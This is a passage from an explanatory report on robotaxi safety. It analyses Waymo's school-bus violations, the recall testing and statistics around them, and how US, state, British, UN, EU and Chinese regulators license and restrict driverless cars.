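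In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two robotaxis. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that two or three more violations followed. A parking-lot test can show whether the car recognises the lights and stop arms of each type of bus, but it leaves out the surrounding traffic, which matters for a fault that begins when the software wrongly predicts what another vehicle will do.

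NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that, on January 12, 2026, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Three cars passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including some with human drivers. The November fix could not have prevented the Waymo's violation because the agent made the mistake.

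The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta district counted six violations "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If the first happened in May, it came before the software that Waymo blames. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not match a fault that makes a waiting car move off too early. A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and that would need a different repair.

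Koopman calls the episode a collapse of Waymo's safety argument and counts two failed fixes, but there was only one, because the December recall covered software that Waymo had already installed in November. "Collapse" fits the claim that Waymo's testing catches what an update breaks, but it is too strong for the injury claim, since Waymo's rate of injury crashes stayed far below the human benchmark. Koopman is right that the company's earlier miles, most of which its cars drove on other software, could not have revealed this fault.

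He also disputes the comparison with human drivers. Austin had about 200 Waymo cars and 24 Waymo violations, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for the city's other cars. A robotaxi drives perhaps three times as far as a private car, so Waymo's violation rate per mile was about four times that of the other cars over the whole period. Most of Waymo's violations came before the fix.

The same counts allow a rough check on whether the update worked. Nineteen violations in about 13 school weeks is 1.5 a week. By January the total had reached 24, or five more in about five school weeks, when the old rate would have produced about seven. Even if the update had no effect, five or fewer violations would occur roughly a quarter of the time, so the numbers at that point did not show that it had helped.

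On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation had happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times.

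Both statements can be true, because the later incidents may have happened between November and March. At the old Austin rate, Waymo would have had about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026, so the absence of citations is good evidence that something improved. It doesn't prove that the violations stopped, because a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a police force that pursues the case. Waymo also did not say whether the improvement came from its software, its remote staff or its choice of routes. NHTSA will need the company's own count of every stopped school bus its cars met.

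### Controlling the next change

Before each release, engineers rerun old scenes on the new software to check that whatever worked before still works. This is called regression testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts and scores it on collisions and serious injuries. That measure would not penalize a car that passed a stopped school bus without touching anyone. Waymo's criterion for traffic law is better suited to catching such failures because it can score success per encounter, but the company has not published which behaviours it checks this way.

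The tests must also cover how features interact. A car with 40 features has 780 possible pairs, too many to test thoroughly. Engineers can narrow them down by listing every feature that uses the output of the part they have changed. Waymo's August release changed predictions, so the list would have included the feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, and engineers could have seen from its name that it was worth trying with a school bus. Each school bus test must run until the bus drives away, since a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. Engineers should add every violation found on the road to the test set, as *In the Driver's Seat* recommends for field failures generally.

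Monitoring after release should count encounters as well as miles. The 12 citations came from about 17 million miles, or 0.7 per million. If Waymo had given the release to 5 per cent of its cars for a week, they would have driven 100,000 miles, with a 93 per cent chance of no citation. Even if the true rate of violations had been ten times higher, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance of no citation. Cars on a trial in July would also meet almost no school buses. It would be better to delay the wider rollout until the trial cars had met 300 stopped buses with their signals on. If none of the cars moved off early, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate per encounter was below 1 per cent.

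The company should set a pass mark for each fix before installing it. At 1.5 violations a week, two clean school weeks are enough to show that the rate has fallen, but it takes about 20 clean weeks to show that it has fallen to a tenth. The count should include every violation, whatever the cause. Parents do not care whether the software or a remote agent sent the car past the bus, and a company that counts only the fault it has repaired will declare success too early. Waymo's June 2026 fix for closed freeway lanes, which also failed, needed the same kind of check.

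The company also has to be able to undo a change. Waymo traced the fault to one release, so going back to the previous version would have removed it without waiting for new code. But older software lacks later fixes and may not work with newer maps or hardware, so engineers have to keep the last good version compatible and tested, and practise reinstalling it on part of the fleet.

If rolling back the software would bring back a worse problem, the company can restrict what the cars do. Koopman suggests removing stopped school buses from the ODD until the company has proved its fix, and notes that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Under a simpler rule, cars would treat every stopped school bus as if its signals were on, and remote staff could not override that. This would have guarded against both the software fault and the agent's wrong answer, though cars would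 sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

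## Who gives permission, and on what evidence

A company can restrict its own cars after a bad update, but it earns money only while they are on the road, so governments make some of these decisions themselves. Some governments require evidence before the first driverless trip, while others act only after a problem occurs. The difference matters most in dense traffic, where a robotaxi can block a street for an hour without causing a crash.

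### United States: certify first, investigate later

American manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve a car before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how software drives. A company whose car meets them therefore needs no federal permission to run it driverless in a crowded city centre, and need not show NHTSA how the car handles a queue, a police officer or a blackout. Zoox had to ask for an exemption because its car has no steering wheel.

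NHTSA's main powers apply once the cars are on the road. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and they now have five days to report the serious ones. NHTSA can then investigate, demand data and order a recall. It can start an investigation quickly. It opened one into Tesla's Cybercab a day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Investigations take longer to finish, and the cars usually keep driving in the meantime. NHTSA was still checking Waymo's school bus repair almost 13 months after it opened its first investigation.

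Crash reports also don't alert NHTSA when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. On July 8, 2026, the agency wrote to the major developers about such cases. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), the letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, obstructed ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which ISO 21448 covers. It planned to hear the developers' solutions by the end of the month.

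A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the federal government was developing safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. These would fill the gap in the standards, but federal rules usually take years to write.

Two bills in Congress address narrower problems. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced in July, would set national standards to stop automated cars impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The Connected Vehicle Security Act would ban vehicles and connected components linked to China, regardless of how well the cars drive. Its sponsors announced an agreement with congressional leaders on December 2, according to CollisionWeek's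 *U.S. Lawmakers Reach Deal on Bill to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026).

States have begun to license the software themselves. Texas started requiring state authorisation in 2026, which a company obtains mainly by declaring that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and by filing a plan for emergency crews. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo in Houston tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane in March, and that another drove into floodwater in April. Waymo could have signed such a declaration in good faith before either incident.

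### California: permits in stages

California requires much more. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver aboard and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the rules the most comprehensive in the country.

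Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. A fleet that matched the human benchmark of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles would have about an 83 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A fleet with ten times that rate would still have about a 15 per cent chance. The miles are more useful for showing whether the cars get stuck, which happens more often than injury crashes and which applicants must also report.

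The safety case therefore matters more than the miles driven. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the case has to cover faults, the limits of the design, AI, cybersecurity and operations, and that the DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the case. The DMV doesn't have to consult them, and the $3,275 application fee would pay for very little of their time.

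The requirement closest to a test for dense traffic is in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. An applicant must identify the conditions, explicitly including traffic, in which its cars cannot drive reliably, and describe how the cars will react to those conditions. But the company chooses these limits itself, and if it lists none for traffic, the regulation has no threshold for density, waiting time or crowd size to check that against.

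A company also needs new approval, and usually 25,000 more test miles, to add a new area, a new type of road or new operating hours, or to lift a restriction it has declared. Software updates are not on that list, so the August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses would not have needed a new application under these rules.

Requiring approval for every release would delay safety fixes. The DMV allows itself 30 business days just to tell an applicant whether its paperwork is complete. Waymo installed its school bus fix within 18 days of ordering it, but could have waited longer than that for approval. A better rule would require the company to file the results of a fixed set of tests with each release, but let it deploy without waiting for an answer.

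### Restrictions, citations and reports

The DMV's new powers are stronger once cars are on the road. It can cut a fleet's size, area, hours or permitted weather, or require a person aboard, without cancelling the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force while it waits.

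Waymo's freeway ban was an early use of this power. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must submit data showing that it has dealt with the fault, but the regulation sets no pass mark for that data. The DMV should publish one before it decides whether to lift the ban, including how many closures, and what kinds, the cars must obey.

Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which they could not do when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno in 2025. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine. It is useful because it gives the DMV a record of violations from someone other than the company, though officers will see only a small share of them.

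Companies must also report their mileage and every "vehicle immobilization" each quarter, including how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether another of the company's cars was stuck within 50 metres. Waymo would not give San Francisco's supervisors these facts after the blackout. But the definition covers only a car that someone has to retrieve or drive, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then moves off by itself doesn't count. If every car that wasn't retrieved during the blackout moved off this way, the reports would have included only about 4 per cent of the stops of two minutes or more, based on the city's count of retrievals. The state should count every stop in a live lane that lasts longer than, say, two minutes and is not part of an ordinary queue.

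### What San Francisco wants added

The state's emergency rules also took effect on July 1, three days before the fireworks jam. A company's staff must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and if an official tells the company to keep its cars out of an area, it must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so a car boxed in by a crowd can still be there an hour later. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some tow trucks took three to four hours to remove disabled cars on July 4 because the trucks were stuck in the same traffic.

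Mayor Daniel Lurie's letter asks the state to require companies to clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, reroute their fleets during emergencies, share live data with city agencies, and show through testing that they can withstand surges in traffic and demand. "Prove it before you deploy it," he wrote. Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches, according to News Anyway.

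The surge test would add the most. The other three demands mainly help a city once cars are stuck, while the test would show beforehand how many are likely to get stuck. It would have to include tow trucks as well as robotaxis.

### Britain, the United Nations and the European Union

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and a named company then becomes responsible for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge aboard also needs a licensed operator. Regulators can suspend an authorisation, and inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, which is a stronger response than the United States had when Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports.

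The careful and competent standard applies on crowded streets as well as empty ones, but the draft safety principles set no figures for blocked junctions or slow recoveries. Ministers aimed to allow pilots from spring 2026 and the full system from the second half of 2027. Baidu began tests on London's roads with Uber and Freenow in late July and plans to carry the public in 2027, according to FintecDaily, a Chinese financial news site.

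The regulation that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 would normally take effect early in 2027. It combines an audit of the company's safety management, an assessment of its safety case, physical tests, and monitoring once the cars are in service. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals, so a company does not have to repeat the whole process in each country. The United States does not take part. Traffic law, road markings and police hand signals differ between countries, so a company approved in Germany should still have to show that its cars respond correctly to a traffic officer's hand signals in Naples.

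The European Union has had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs. Its indicative target is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is one death per 150 million miles, somewhat better than the American average of one per 92 million. At 60 miles an hour, it is one per 600 million. A per-hour target therefore allows more deaths per mile in slow city traffic than on fast roads, and like any death rate, it does not count blocked streets.

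### China: a freeze and an unexplained restart

Chinese cities grant permits for robotaxis, under the supervision of national ministries. After Baidu's cars stopped across Wuhan, the authorities froze new permissions for Baidu and its rivals in April 2026. Companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, start trials or enter new cities, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). Three national agencies told cities with robotaxis to carry out full safety reviews.

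The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that those reviews ended in late June and some cities began issuing permits again in July. The developer Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen, which had also lowered its barriers to entry. Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan that month, some with safety drivers aboard. By August passengers could hail them in outer districts, but the service avoided the crowded centre, according to FintecDaily. One user who tried it in the Caidian district found no car available.

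Keeping the cars out of the busiest streets is a sensible first step. But in early September Baidu still had not disclosed the cause of the outage or the details of its repairs, although a Wuhan transport official had said in April that the findings would be made public. The authorities may have demanded good evidence in private, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence about dense traffic a company must now provide, and Baidu's competitors cannot check their own systems for the same fault.

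### Approval first or action afterwards

| Authority | What a company must show about dense traffic before the first driverless trip | Main power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing specific | Investigations and recalls |
| Texas | A declaration that the cars can obey traffic law | Withdrawing authorisation |
| California | A safety case, test miles and its own list of traffic limits | Immediate restrictions on area, hours or fleet size |
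| Britain | That the cars drive as safely as careful and competent humans | Suspending authorisation, and prosecution for hiding safety information |
| UN regulation | An audited safety case and tests | Monitoring in service and withdrawal of approval |
| China | Requirements vary by city, and the findings of the 2026 reviews are not public | Halting permits across the industry |

Delaying approval can lead to more injuries. By the company's own benchmark, Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, keeping such a fleet off the road for six months would mean about 320 more injury crashes. Steven Greenhut, in R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, calls the state's permitting processes notoriously slow and bureaucratic. Approval also misses many problems. Waymo already had California permits when its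 cars froze in the blackout and when they drove into closed lanes. Its cars also failed around school buses in Texas, which required no such permit at the time.

The injury argument depends on the safety record of the company making it. A newcomer's cars may be worse than human drivers, and delaying them could prevent crashes. If regulators act only after an incident, someone has to be hurt or obstructed first, often a pedestrian or an ambulance patient who never chose to take part. Because a company's cars all run the same software, a fault can also recur many times before a regulator finishes investigating the first case.

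Some failures are also foreseeable, because power cuts, crowded events and overloaded phone networks are common in cities. If a regulator had asked Waymo in 2024 how many requests its cars would send to staff if a third of San Francisco's traffic signals went dark, it could have found the backlog of requests without any driverless miles. Before launch, a company can show how its cars and staff cope with a simulated blackout, even though it can't yet show a lower death rate.

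Regulators should therefore require rehearsals in advance and judge crash rates as the miles accumulate. They can also tie the size of the fleet to the evidence. The hypothetical company whose 40 staff could support 600 cars in a blackout might receive a permit for 600, and for more after it supported more in another rehearsal. This costs the company less than a ban and limits how many cars can fail together.

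### Independent tests and shared data

A person has to drive with an examiner to get a driving licence, but California's rules have no equivalent for software. The DMV reads the company's account of its own tests, and the company certifies that it is satisfied with them. The Michigan researchers' track tests of a Tesla showed that outsiders can examine a car without the maker's help, at least for a few manoeuvres. A state could run similar tests of how a car handles officers' hand signals, blocked junction exits and closed lanes, and keep the variations secret. Answering bigger questions, such as how a whole fleet copes with a network failure, requires access to the company's simulator and staff.

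Regulators also need crash reports and mileage together. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. California now collects both crash reports and mileage from every company with a permit. It gets the full text of the reports, parts of which companies can keep out of the public federal version. It has also written the federal reporting requirements into its own rules, so they would still apply there if NHTSA withdrew its order.

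The recording requirement is less complete because it does not cover the time after a collision. A car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the impact and keep it for three years. Cruise's robotaxi dragged the woman after the collision, so the mandatory recording could have ended before the most serious mistake began. Requiring cars to record until someone has secured them would be a simple correction.

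It would also help if companies shared incidents, so that when one company's cars pass a stopped school bus or drive through a police traffic break, every other developer could turn that event into a test. Regulators could publish each serious incident as a scenario, with positions, speeds and timings but no personal data, and ask all permit holders to run it and report their results. Describing what the other road users did would reveal very little about a company's software, though companies may still object that it exposes trade secrets.

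### What a city should control

Cities have to deal with streets blocked by automated cars, but they usually have little say over which companies run the cars. In California, a company must tell the local authority which roads it will use, on which days and at what hours, but it does not need the authority's agreement. In Britain, by contrast, a robotaxi pilot that resembles a taxi service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

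A Washington, DC, bill by councilmember Charles Allen would add a driverless testing phase, allow limited passenger service by 2028, and cap automated vehicles at 800 across all operators, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Waymo had about that many in the whole Bay Area during the San Francisco blackout. The cap would limit how many cars could block the streets, but 800 stalled cars would still be far too many for a city to move.

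The case against city control is that companies would face different rules in each city, and that a city might use safety as a pretext for other aims. In Washington, unions oppose the spread of driverless cars partly over the loss of driving jobs. That is a legitimate concern, but it is separate from safety questions such as whether the software can recognise a police officer.

State and national governments are better placed than cities to judge how a car drives, because the software is the same everywhere and few cities could afford the experts. But cities know which streets flood, where ambulances leave the hospital and when a stadium empties. They should be able to close those places to robotaxis at set times, and to limit the number of robotaxis to what local tow crews and kerb space can handle. A city that sets a cap should say publicly which rehearsal results would persuade it to raise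 the cap.
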